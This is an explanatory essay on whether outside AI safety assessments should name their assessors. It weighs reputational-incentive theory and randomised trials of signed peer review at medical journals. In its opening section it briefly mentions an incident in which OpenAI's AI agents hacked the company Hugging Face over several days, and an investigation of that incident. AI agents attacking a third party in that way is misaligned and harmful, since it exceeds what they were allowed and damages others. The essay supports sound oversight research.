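# Should third-party AI safety assessments be published with the assessors named?

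## What it means to name an assessor

A third-party assessment is an evaluation, review or investigation of an AI developer's models or safety practices by an outside organisation or individual, called the assessor. These assessments concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers use outside assessors partly because they cannot make everything public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outside assessors see it and share their evidence and conclusions. Readers who cannot check the underlying material have to rely on the assessor, and may want to know who that was.

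The developer and the assessor can handle a finished assessment in four ways. They can keep it private. They can publish it without names, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) does when it describes biological-risk tests by a panel of unnamed experts. They can publish it under an organisation's name. The same post credits a report on the model GPT-5 to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Or they can name the individuals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face over several days, lists Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk as contributors.

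### Publication, names and audience

People debating openness often treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone publishes the report, whom it names, and who learns the names (the developer, a regulator or the public). A developer can announce that a well-known organisation examined its model without releasing any of the findings. A detailed public report can name no one, and a regulator can hold a list of assessors that the public never sees.

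An assessment can be published to different degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose that the developer's board and relevant executives receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. An auditor who signs that attestation is vouching for a report that most readers won't see in full.

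An organisation's name lets a reader find out who funds it and what it has published before, but not whether the people who did the assessment had the right training. People listed on a document also don't always endorse all of it. Brundage and several dozen co-authors state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by anyone's employer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on the terms under which outsiders should work inside AI companies. Its signatories signed in a personal capacity and gave their affiliations for identification only. An assessment could name people on similarly loose terms, or require everyone listed to stand behind every finding.

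A report can also describe its assessors without naming them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template that covers, among other things, the auditors' expertise, track record and perspective. To protect privacy, the template lets auditors anonymise their backgrounds and report them in aggregate. A reader might then learn that a team included two virologists and a former employee of the developer, but not who they were.

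Most of the evidence on naming comes from fields such as journal peer review, where a reviewer can stay hidden from the author. An AI assessor can seldom stay hidden from the developer, because the developer grants access to an unreleased model, usually under contract. OpenAI, for example, has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Leaving names off the published report therefore hides an assessor from the public and from other possible clients or employers, but not from the developer, which has the most reason to resent a bad finding. An intermediary could hide assessors from the developer too, by recruiting the experts and passing on their findings.

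### Kinds of AI assessment

In an independent evaluation, the assessor applies its own methods to a question about a model's capabilities or risks, often before release. In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests, and the assessor examines whether they measure what they should and whether the results support the developer's conclusions. This suits experiments that few outsiders have the equipment or staff to repeat. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. Probing by subject experts resembles red-teaming, but its aim is to judge capability. Specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and rate how much the model helped, for instance how far it could bring a novice towards competent laboratory work.

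Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong and reconstructs what the models and the people around them did. Embedded assessment, the newest kind, places outsiders inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Tests at that stage come too late to prevent harm from the company's earlier internal use of the model, and they reveal little about the company's own monitoring and controls.

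The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts assessments by function. The assessor may confirm the developer's own work, test the developer's safety claims by different methods, or provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

How much an assessor's name matters to a reader depends on the type of assessment. When an expert panel fills in questionnaires, each member contributes a few scores to a pooled result, and the design of the questionnaire may matter more than any one respondent. A methodology review or an incident investigation depends on a handful of people's judgement about what the evidence means, so a reader has much more reason to ask who they were.

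### Peer review and its two reforms

Journals have argued for decades about whether to name peer reviewers, and have run experiments on it. Peer review is the scrutiny of scholarly work by other specialists, most often before a journal publishes it. An editor invites specialists to read a submitted manuscript, and each writes a report on whether the methods and reasoning are sound and, at many journals, whether the result is important enough to print. The editor uses the reports to reject the paper, ask for changes or accept it. In single-blind review, the most common form, reviewers know who the author is but the author does not know who they are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. The reports normally stay in the publisher's files. *Ten considerations for open peer review* describes the conventional model as anonymous (partly or wholly), selective and opaque.

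Two reforms of journal peer review are relevant to naming AI assessors. Under open identities, the journal discloses reviewers' names to the authors, the readers or both. Under open reports, it publishes the reviews. A journal can adopt either reform without the other, for example by giving reviewers' names only to the authors and publishing no reviews, or by publishing reviews without names.

The phrase "open peer review" covers both open identities and open reports, so loose claims about its effects are hard to use. Ross-Hellauer (2017), in *What is open peer review?*, collected 122 definitions of the term and found 22 different combinations of seven features. Open identities appeared in 110 of the definitions and open reports in 72; 41 included only open identities, and 29 included exactly those two features. Definitions of "open identities" also differ. Ross-Hellauer defines it as authors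 and reviewers knowing who the other is, whereas *Decisions, decisions*, an article on journals' review practices, defines it as publishing the referees' names. Reviewers risk an author's anger under both definitions, but they risk looking foolish in front of the whole field only under the second.

*Decisions, decisions* adds that some journals name only the referees who agree to it. Comparing signed with unsigned reviews at such a journal gives only weak evidence about the effect of signing, because reviewers who agree to be named may be more senior or may have liked the paper. A trial that randomly assigns reviewers to sign or not avoids this problem.

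AI assessment roughly resembles peer review, with the developer as author and the assessor as reviewer, but nobody quite fills the role of the editor, who chooses the reviewers and decides what to do with their reports. A developer often chooses and pays its own assessors, and OpenAI also reserves the right to approve what they publish.

### Candor, quality, recruitment and bias

Naming could change an assessment in at least four respects, and a practice that helps with one may do damage in another.

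| Outcome | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Candor | Willingness to state unfavourable findings as strongly as the evidence warrants | Compare the severity of named and unnamed assessments of the same work |
| Quality | Accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness | Count the known errors that assessors find; have independent judges rate the reports; compare assessors who had the same evidence |
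| Recruitment | Whether qualified people take on the work | Refusal rate (the share of people asked to review or assess who decline); time that each assessment takes |
| Bias | A tilt in the findings that the evidence does not explain | Compare findings from assessors with and without a given tie to the developer or author |

Candor is the hardest to measure. If reviewers who sign their reports recommend rejection less often, they may be holding back, or anonymous reviewers may be harsher than the papers deserve. Comparing the severity of the reports can't show which explanation is right without an independent measure of the papers' quality.

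A journal trial can measure the quality of reviews by using a manuscript whose errors the researchers already know. Researchers can't score AI assessments this way because nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since two auditors who both hope for more work from a developer might reach the same mild verdict. Journals also rarely achieve such agreement; in studies that Ross-Hellauer cites, reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance.

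Refusals do more harm in a small field. A journal editor whose first choice declines can usually ask someone else, but few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may rationally turn down work on the highest-risk systems for fear of liability. Assessments of those systems could be lost even if the overall refusal rate did not change.

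Bias can come from a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway an assessor's judgment or reasonably appear to. It can also come from prejudice, and studies of journals have examined whether reviewers treat authors differently because of their gender, nationality or institution. In AI, the obvious way to look for bias is to compare assessors the developer pays with those it does not. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biosecurity risks, discloses in all its public reports whether it received funding. If every assessor did so, researchers could begin to make that comparison. Outsiders have more difficulty tracing an individual team member's ties, such as a past job or a pending application, without that person's name.

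### The case for and the case against

Supporters of naming expect people to take more care over work that carries their name. In journals, they argue, signing reviews discourages careless or rude remarks, gives reviewers credit for otherwise unseen work, and exposes conflicts of interest. They also think it unfair for anonymous reviewers to judge authors. The argument that naming builds trust applies with some force to AI, where readers often cannot see the evidence. People in the field told Staufer and colleagues that they judge evaluators mainly by reputation and by impressions of earlier work, which is possible only if they know whose work it was. A public record of names would let good assessors carry their reputations from one employer to the next, and would let readers notice when the same few people keep vouching for the same company.

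Opponents reply that anonymity lets reviewers be blunt. *Peer review and the publication process* describes the worry that named reviewers will be less honest and less critical because they fear revenge, and adds that some may criticise too much in order to look rigorous. An AI assessor may depend on the developer for access, the next contract or a future job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company might sue if its share price fell after an honest audit, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that continues after an unflattering result. Organisations face these threats too, but individuals have fewer resources to withstand them, and some experts may decline the work. Staufer and colleagues want audit reports to describe the auditors, but in their own research they let the ten experts they interviewed choose their level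 of anonymity so that the experts would speak candidly.

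## What incentives predict when experts are named

Supporters and opponents of naming both assume that experts care what other people think of them. Economists have worked out in some detail what follows from that assumption. In their theories, an expert knows something the public doesn't, reports on it, and later profits from a reputation for being well informed. Theories about how hard experts work mostly favour visibility, but theories about what experts say once the work is done are much less favourable to it.

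### Working harder

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, cites the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that an employer is never worse off for learning more about a worker who might slack. This applies to an assessor who could skim a developer's risk report instead of checking the data. The result has exceptions. For example, people whose ability is already well known have less reason to work hard to prove it.

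Visser, Swank and Suurmond (2004), in *On the bad reputation of reputational concerns*, studied experts who must work to find out whether a project is worthwhile, where only able experts learn anything from the effort. Experts' concern for their reputation benefits society when they don't know how able they are, but has mixed effects when they do. In that case, able experts work harder to avoid being mistaken for incompetent ones, while incompetent experts make inefficient, unconventional decisions to pass as able.

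Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests that people often engage in "preemptive self-criticism" if they learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their views to an audience whose opinions they don't know. A developer would get little of this benefit if it waited until the assessors had finished to decide whether to name them.

### Saying what people expect

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses whether an expert who cares only about their reputation for ability will pass on what they know. The expert privately sees a signal about some fact, such as whether a stock is worth buying, and then sends a report. Later the truth comes out, and an evaluator compares it with the report and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert doesn't know their own ability, can't prove what the signal was, and can't influence the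 truth or what the evaluator learns about it.

Suppose the evaluator trusts the expert to be honest and judges the expert's ability by comparing the report with the truth. The expert can estimate which report is likely to make the best impression, and it often isn't the honest one. An evaluator who understands this can't keep assuming the expert is honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously in strength, complete honesty is impossible outside special cases. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what everyone expected beforehand, because an extreme report looks like it came from a bad signal.

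If the signal is a simple yes or no, honesty can survive, but only when the question is open enough. Suppose that a certain type of AI model is dangerous with probability 0.1, and that an assessor's test is right 80% of the time whether the model is dangerous or safe. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would give these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
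| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of danger is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. An assessor who wants to be proved right will therefore ignore the alarm and call the model safe, which is still correct 69% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive a general condition under which, with a test of this accuracy, honest reporting is possible only if the prior probability of danger is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the expert's report conveys no information. Readers who understand the incentive will also ignore a report that the model is safe and keep their estimate of the danger at 10%, whereas an honest report of "no alarm" would have lowered it to below 3%.

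The public may well prefer the warning. For every 1,000 models, passing on the alarms produces 180 needless warnings and catches 80 dangers, so it is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than 180/80 = 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. If the danger is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio is presumably far higher. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show more generally that letting the public see how an expert's decisions turned out can do harm when one kind of error is worse than the other, because it pushes experts towards the answer that is most likely to be right. Earlier work had found that it could only improve their decisions.

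This arithmetic counts a false alarm and a missed catastrophe equally against the assessor. Readers might forgive several false alarms more readily than one miss, and if they punish a miss more than 2.25 times as heavily as a false alarm, the assessor will warn. On the other hand, a developer that adds safeguards after a warning may prevent the harm, making the warning look mistaken. The theory leaves out this effect because it assumes that a report can't change what happens next.

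Whether extra effort helps also depends on these numbers. When the prior chance of danger is 10%, a test must be right more than 90% of the time before an assessor of this kind will report an alarm. If naming spurs the assessor to improve the test from 80% to 95%, about 68% of alarms indicate real danger, and the assessor will report them. If the best achievable test is right 85% of the time, extra work can't change the report, so someone who cares only about reputation has no reason to do it.

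### Herding, and the opposite error

Adding assessors doesn't necessarily help. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, consider experts who speak one after another about the same question. Each hears the earlier reports, and after a while opinion becomes so settled that later experts add nothing, even though the question is still open. If the assessors again use the 80% test and start from an even chance of danger, one honest reassuring report lowers the chance to 20%, and a second to about 6%. A third assessor whose test raises an alarm would still do better to agree with the first two. Assessors who submit their findings before seeing anyone else's avoid this problem.

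Conformity can also work against the developer. An example of Prat's carries over to red-teaming. Half of all models have a hidden flaw, and half of all red-teamers are skilled. Unskilled ones are no better than a coin toss. Skilled ones always detect a flaw that exists, but they too are no better than a coin toss on a model that has none. If readers take reports at face value, they will put the chance that a red-teamer is skilled at:

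- 2/3 after a claimed flaw that proves real, and 1/2 after one that doesn't;
- zero after a report of no flaw if one later turns up, and 1/2 if none does.

Claiming a flaw is never worse for the red-teamer and sometimes better, so every red-teamer claims one, and only half of the reports are right. If readers learned only whether each red-teamer had been right, not what they had reported, red-teamers would do better by reporting honestly, and 5/8 of reports would be right. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which finding people take as a sign of skill.

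Prat separates information about what an expert did from information about how it turned out. Only the fear of failure deters conformity, so exposing an expert's actions does the most harm when the consequences stay hidden. Another tester can check within days whether a jailbreak works, but a judgement that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe may go untested for years. Prat cites as possible real-world support a comparison in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension sponsors discuss strategy directly with their managers. This is weak evidence because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

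*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment with 94 participants. A reporter saw the colour of a ball's outer shell and told an evaluator, truthfully or not, what it was. The evaluator then saw the colour of the hidden core, which stood for the truth, and judged how likely the ball was to have come from an urn in which shells and cores always matched. The higher that judgement, the more the reporter was paid. Reporters planned to be honest about an orange shell 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were blue.

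In theory, reporters can be honest in the 60% condition but not in the 80% condition. Their behaviour changed in the predicted direction, but it was less clear-cut. Many misreported even where honesty was slightly better for them, and about 30% were mostly honest in both conditions. So some assessors will probably report an alarm regardless of the effect on their reputation. Meloso and colleagues also found that evaluators were bad at recognising when reporters had reason to mislead them. Readers of AI assessments may similarly take an empty reassurance at face value.

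Assessors who work in a team also have to be candid with each other before they can be candid with the public. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled committee members who care about their careers, discuss what they know and then vote. In the model, members share everything when the discussion is secret, but under full transparency nobody admits to being poorly informed. A laboratory experiment largely confirmed these predictions. Signing a joint report discloses less than publishing who said what in the team's meetings.

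### Publishing the evidence and judging the method

These results depend heavily on the expert being unable to prove what the signal was, but AI assessors often can. If the assessor in the alarm example publishes the test results, readers can see the alarm for themselves, and the assessor would have to explain it away to call the model safe. The assessor has to commit to publishing before running the test, because otherwise they could leave out an awkward result. Redaction weakens this remedy because it can also hide awkward results.

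Stating a probability also helps. The assessor in the example could answer only "dangerous" or "safe", and neither conveyed a 31% chance of danger. Suppose readers score a stated probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting danger as 1 and safety as 0, with lower scores better. An assessor who says 31% after an alarm can expect a score of about 0.21. Repeating the public's 10% gives 0.26, and saying 0% gives 0.31, so the assessor can expect the best score by reporting their actual estimate.

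Few readers score assessors like this, and a single assessment gives them little to go on. If readers go back to judging assessors by how clever they seem, the old incentives return. In *Professional advice*, experts can send any message they like, but at best they credibly convey the direction of their evidence, not its strength. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who know how good they are may even overstate their confidence, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Probabilities are therefore most useful when the evidence behind them is also public.

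Readers can also judge an assessor on method, without waiting to see who was right. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, ask how to get experts to admit ignorance. In their example, an environmental agency asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. A competent scientist learns either the answer or that the literature doesn't contain one. An incompetent scientist learns neither. Checking later whether the chemical was harmful doesn't make uninformed scientists admit their ignorance, since a guess might be right and a wrong guess looks no worse than an admission. Checking whether the question was answerable works better, because competent scientists can then say "I don't know" and expect the check to confirm that the literature had no answer.

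AI assessors face many questions of this sort. A two-week test without access to a developer's internal safeguards may be unable to show that a model is safe, and a reader trained in research methods can see that without knowing whether the model is safe. Backus and Little suggest peer review, consulting several experts, and having people with methodological training evaluate the experts. They add that experts can admit uncertainty more easily when they are paid a flat fee and the client is unlikely to hire them again. Many AI assessors, however, hope for more work from the same few developers.

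### Which audience learns the name

Most of the theories above assume the expert has a single audience. A real assessor has several, and publishing the assessor's name informs only those who didn't already know it. The main difference from peer review is that an AI developer usually knows the name already. Signing a journal review reveals the reviewer's name to the paper's author, who has the strongest motive for revenge and may later referee the reviewer's own papers.

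Publishing assessors' names adds little to a developer's power to retaliate, because the developer can withhold the next contract or refuse to hire a critic either way. Naming adds more if the developer dealt only with an organisation and never learned which staff wrote the harshest passages. It might also restrain the developer slightly, since outsiders can notice when a known critic stops getting access.

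Naming assessors publicly mainly exposes them to people outside the assessment. Readers can look up their record and ties. Future employers, including rival developers, can see whether they are rigorous or troublesome. Politicians can summon or denounce the person behind a finding they dislike. Attackers can learn whom to harass, or whose accounts might hold confidential details of a model. Some of these groups reward accuracy, while others care only about the conclusion.

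A simple calculation shows how the developer and the readers together affect an assessor's incentives. Suppose that a warning costs the assessor *D* in lost business, named or not, and that turning out right is worth *R* if readers know the assessor's name. *P* is the chance of danger after an alarm. A purely self-interested assessor who isn't named stays silent, because a warning would only lose them *D*. If the same assessor is named, a warning is worth *PR* − *D* on average and silence is worth (1 − *P*)*R*, so they warn if (2*P* − 1)*R* is greater than *D*.

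If the chance of danger was 50% before the test, an alarm from the 80% test raises *P* to 0.8, and naming leads the assessor to warn when *R* is more than about 1.7 times *D*. In the original example, *P* is 0.31 and the left-hand side is negative, so naming gives the assessor another reason to stay silent besides the developer's displeasure. Independent funding would reduce *D*, but it wouldn't remove the reason that naming adds.

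### Predictions

A direct test of these theories would compare what experts reported with what they privately knew, and Ottaviani and Sørensen concede that researchers rarely have access to the latter. AI assessors' test logs could eventually supply it. In the meantime, evidence from other fields can test several predictions:

- Naming increases effort. Named experts should take longer and write better reports, especially if they knew from the start that their names would appear.
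- Criticism becomes milder when signing reveals the critic to the person criticised. Publishing a name that this person already knows should have a smaller effect.
- Named experts stay closer to the expected answer, most of all when expectations are strong, and later speakers echo earlier ones. Central banks that began to publish transcripts of their meetings offer a test.
- Conformity is weaker where the truth soon comes out or where experts publish their evidence.
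- More people decline the work when naming exposes them to a new and hostile audience. Refusals should therefore rise more in journals, where signing reveals the reviewer to the author, than in AI assessment, unless the subject is politically contentious or attracts threats.

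## Randomised trials of signed peer review

The best evidence on how naming affects expert criticism comes from a few medical journals that tested signed peer review between the mid-1990s and 2004. In an earlier study at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, McNutt, Evans and colleagues sent 127 manuscripts to two reviewers each and asked the reviewers to sign, but let them decline (*The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, 1990). 43% signed, according to Godlee's *Making Reviewers Visible* (2002). Editors judged the signed reviews more constructive and courteous, though no better overall, and the signers were more likely to recommend acceptance. The later trials removed this self-selection by assigning signing at random.

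### The trials and their audiences

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal based in London, first tested revealing reviewers' names only to each other. In a trial that Susan van Rooyen and several colleagues published in 1998, two reviewers read each manuscript, and the researchers chose at random whether to ask them to show each other their signed reports. The manuscripts' authors never learned the reviewers' names. The trial included 527 consecutive manuscripts and also tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers made a difference.

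In a second trial, reported in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Two groups had to sign their reports and two did not. Within each pair, one group could see who had written the paper and the other could not. A fifth group reviewed the paper anonymously in the usual way, without knowing about the study. Of the 420 reviewers, 221 (53%) sent back a report.

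Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, then tested naming reviewers to a manuscript's authors, the people reviewers have most reason to fear. For each of 125 consecutive manuscripts, they randomly chose one reviewer to be named and one to stay anonymous, to compare two reviews of the same paper. The journal did not always pass on the name as planned, but the reviewers chosen to be named wrote their reports expecting that it would.

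The *British Journal of Psychiatry* published a similar trial in 2000. The editor first asked the 322 reviewers on the journal's database whether they would let authors know their names, and 245 agreed. Over the next 18 months the researchers randomly assigned 408 reviews to be signed or unsigned, so the same person might sign one review and not the next. Reviewers returned 358. The *Journal of the Danish Medical Association* later repeated the *BMJ*'s paired design in a much smaller medical community, with 190 manuscripts and 364 usable reviews, and published the results in 2012.

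The *BMJ*'s last trial in the series is the most relevant to AI, because authors in both groups knew who had reviewed their work, as developers usually know who assessed theirs. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, randomised 558 manuscripts in 1999 and 2000, and 471 remained after exclusions. One reviewer read each manuscript and signed a report for its authors. The journal told reviewers in one group that it might also post the signed report on its website if it published the paper. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of telling reviewers that the public, as well as the authors, might read their signed reports.

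### How the trials scored a review

Most of the trials used the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire that an editor fills in after reading a review. The version in the *BMJ*'s 1999 and 2010 trials has seven items. Five cover how well the reviewer discussed the importance of the research question, the originality of the work, its methods, its presentation and the interpretation of its results. The other two cover whether the reviewer's comments were constructive and substantiated. The editor scores each item from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the review's score is the average.

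Two editors scored each review without knowing which group the reviewer was in. The paper's author also scored it, before hearing the journal's decision. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 points, a tenth of the four-point range, would matter to an editor. That equals nearly three points in total across the seven items. In the 1999 trial the two editors agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.66 between their total scores.

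An editor using the instrument can judge a review's content and tone, but not whether its criticisms are correct. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that a review full of mistaken objections could score well. The instrument also has no item for how critical the review is.

### Quality and errors detected

The table compares signed with unsigned reviews, except for the 2010 trial, which compared reviews that might go online with signed reviews that only the authors would see. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

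| Trial | Who would learn the name | Quality | Time | Advice on publication | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | The other reviewer | Slightly higher if signed, by less than 0.4 | No significant difference in early results | No significant difference in early results | No significant difference |
| *BMJ*, planted errors, 1998 | Authors | Errors noted, out of 8: 1.7 and 1.8 in signed groups, 2.1 and 1.9 in unsigned | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
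| *BMJ*, 1999 | Authors | 3.09 v 3.06; difference 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.19) | No significant difference | For publication: 56% v 51%; 5 points (−9 to 19) | 35% v 23%; 12 points (0.2 to 24) |
| Psychiatry, 2000 | Authors | 3.35 v 3.14; difference 0.21 (0.03 to 0.39) | 24 minutes longer (4 to 44) | For rejection: 18% v 33%; 15 points lower (6 to 25) | No comparison |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | Authors and the public | Difference 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.17) | 25 minutes longer (3 to 47) | For acceptance: 62% v 57%; 4 points (−5 to 13) | No comparison |
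| Danish, 2012 | Authors | 3.34 v 3.28; difference 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) | Not reported | For outright rejection: 2.5% v 15% | Not reported |

Signing changed the quality score by less than 0.4 points in every trial, and every interval in the table excludes a change that large, though only narrowly in the psychiatry trial. Early data from the 1998 co-reviewer trial, presented in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), appeared to show no effect. In the final analysis, signed reviews scored higher by a margin that was statistically significant but too small to matter to an editor.

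Authors were somewhat keener on signed reviews. In the 1999 trial they rated signed reviews 0.36 points higher (0.08 to 0.64) for substantiating their comments, and in the Danish trial 55% of authors found the identifiable reviewer's report more helpful, while 36% preferred the anonymous one. But authors' opinions are weak evidence of quality because authors prefer favourable reviews. In the 1999 trial they gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection, while editors scored the two kinds almost equally. A developer's satisfaction with its safety assessor is suspect for the same reason.

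The planted errors give a firmer measure. Godlee, Gale and Martyn found that the signed groups mentioned slightly fewer of the eight weaknesses, but the difference was not significant. Reviewers in every group did badly. They mentioned two weaknesses on average, nobody mentioned more than five, and 16% mentioned none. If most reviewers overlook most of a paper's flaws, signing can have only a limited effect on what the editor learns.

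The error count captures some loss of candor, because a reviewer in a signed group who noticed an error but tactfully left it out would have lowered the group's score. However, a reviewer who called a fatal flaw a minor concern would still have received full credit for reporting it.

### Time and tone

The previous section's theories predict that named experts will work harder, and in two of the trials they did spend longer. In the psychiatry trial, signed reviews took about 120 minutes, compared with 100 for unsigned ones, although reviewers gave their times for only 54% of the reviews. In the 2010 trial, reviewers who knew that their reports might go online took 182 minutes on average, compared with 157 in the other group. The 1999 *BMJ* trial showed no such effect.

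The extra minutes brought no measurable gain in quality in the 2010 trial, so reviewers may have spent them wording their criticisms carefully. The result also does not fully fit the theory that reviewers take longer when they expect readers. The *BMJ* posted reviews only of papers that it accepted, so reviewers who recommended acceptance should have taken the most extra time. They took 22 minutes longer than their counterparts in the other group (interval −7.5 to 52 minutes), which is no more than the average for all reviewers.

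Signed reviews were more polite. Raters in the psychiatry trial scored tone separately, from 1 (abusive) to 5 (excellent), and gave signed reviews 4.51 and unsigned ones 4.27, a difference of 0.25 (0.09 to 0.42). Anonymous reviewers were seldom rude, so signing could not have prevented much abuse. In the Danish trial, 8% of reviewers said their wording would depend on whether the process was open. Politer wording does the reader no harm if it keeps the substance of the criticism, but the tone scores don't measure whether it did.

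### Recommendations

Reviewers' recommendations to accept or reject are the closest these trials come to measuring severity, and the trials' results differ on this. In the psychiatry trial, 30 of 167 signed reviews recommended rejection, compared with 51 of 153 unsigned ones. Signed reviews more often asked for revisions instead, while both groups recommended outright acceptance about equally often. The interval in the table, calculated from these counts, is probably a little too narrow because it treats the reviews as independent, although some people wrote several.

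In the Danish trial, too, identifiable reviewers rejected fewer manuscripts outright (2.5%) than anonymous reviewers did (15%). The researchers reported no significant difference, but they compared average recommendations on a five-point scale, which dilutes a change concentrated in the harshest recommendations. In the 1999 *BMJ* trial, anonymous reviewers recommended rejection for 48% of papers, 8 percentage points more than identified reviewers did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

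The size of the field may explain some of this variation. The *BMJ* draws on a wide international pool, so a reviewer may never deal with the author again. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggested in 2010 that feuds are less likely there than in smaller research communities. Psychiatrists and Danish doctors are more likely to meet the people they criticise, and both groups became noticeably gentler when they signed. Two trials cannot establish that field size explains the difference, and the psychiatry and Danish journals differed from the *BMJ* in other ways, but frontier AI assessment is a far smaller field than psychiatry or Danish medicine.

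In the 2010 trial, where authors knew the reviewer's name whether or not the review might be posted publicly, the prospect of posting had no significant effect on recommendations. This agrees with the prediction that publishing a name matters less when the person criticised already knows it. Two features of the trial weaken the test. The journal posted nothing about rejected papers, so a review that led to a rejection would not appear online. Reviewers also gave their recommendations on a separate questionnaire that the authors did not see, so they could have told the editor to reject the paper while softening their signed report.

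### Refusals

The 1999 *BMJ* trial gives the clearest estimate of how many reviewers a journal loses by asking them to sign. The journal first invited 125 people to review anonymously and another 125 to be identified, and 29 of the first group and 44 of the second declined. That left 96 willing reviewers in the anonymous group and 81 in the identified group, which suggests that signing deterred about one in six of those who would otherwise have agreed. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval running from almost no effect to a loss of nearly a third. Nine of the 44 who declined to be identified gave opposition in principle to open review as their main reason.

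Neither of the 1998 trials showed a significant effect on refusals. The psychiatry journal lost 24% of its reviewers before the trial began, but more than half of them had just not answered a letter. Once reviewers had agreed, they returned signed and unsigned reviews at almost the same rate (87% and 88%).

In the 2010 trial, 568 (55%) of the 1,039 people the *BMJ* approached declined. This figure does not isolate the effect of public posting, because the researchers told people about the study when inviting them but revealed their group only after they agreed, so there is no separate refusal rate for each group. The journal also had no record of its usual refusal rate. No reviewer pulled out after learning that a signed report might go online.

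Refusal rates in a trial may not predict refusal rates once signing is routine. In 1999 the *BMJ* made it normal practice for reviewers to sign the reports sent to authors. According to *Is open peer review the fairest system?* (2010), a commentary in favour of open review, only a handful of reviewers a year gave signing as their reason for declining to review. The true number may be higher, because reviewers who object to signing can say they lack time instead.

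A large journal can absorb these losses. If candidates decide independently, the chance that four in a row decline is 0.3% at a refusal rate of 23% and 1.5% at 35%. With only two candidates, the chance that both decline rises from 5% to 12%, which would be a problem in a field with few qualified assessors.

Refusals also distort the other results, because people who decline never write a review for the researchers to score. The problem is worst in the 2010 trial, where every reviewer had accepted that their review might be posted publicly. Van Rooyen and colleagues concede that such people may already be unusually careful reviewers who are little affected by the prospect of posting.

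The psychiatry journal has rare data on reviewers who refused to take part. It kept sending them papers and scored 57 of their unsigned reviews. These averaged 2.78, compared with 3.14 for participants' anonymous reviews, so by this measure the journal's reviews would have been better on average without these reviewers. The scores don't show whether they were also its frankest critics.

### The pooled analysis and later research

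*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found seven randomised trials of open review in biomedical journals and pooled the results of six. It left out the *BMJ*'s 2010 trial because reviewers in both groups signed. The six included the trials above and one at *The National Medical Journal of India*, which does not fit well with the others. *Does exchanging comments of Indian and non-Indian reviewers improve the quality* (Das Sinha and colleagues, 1999) describes that trial as a test of telling reviewers that they would exchange comments, whereas Bruce and colleagues classify it as revealing one reviewer's identity to the other.

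In the pooled trials, open review improved review quality slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.24), and the trials' results were consistent. In the *BMJ* and psychiatry trials, that is about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, a quarter of the difference that the researchers thought would matter. Review time did not change significantly, although the paper's discussion section states that open review increased it.

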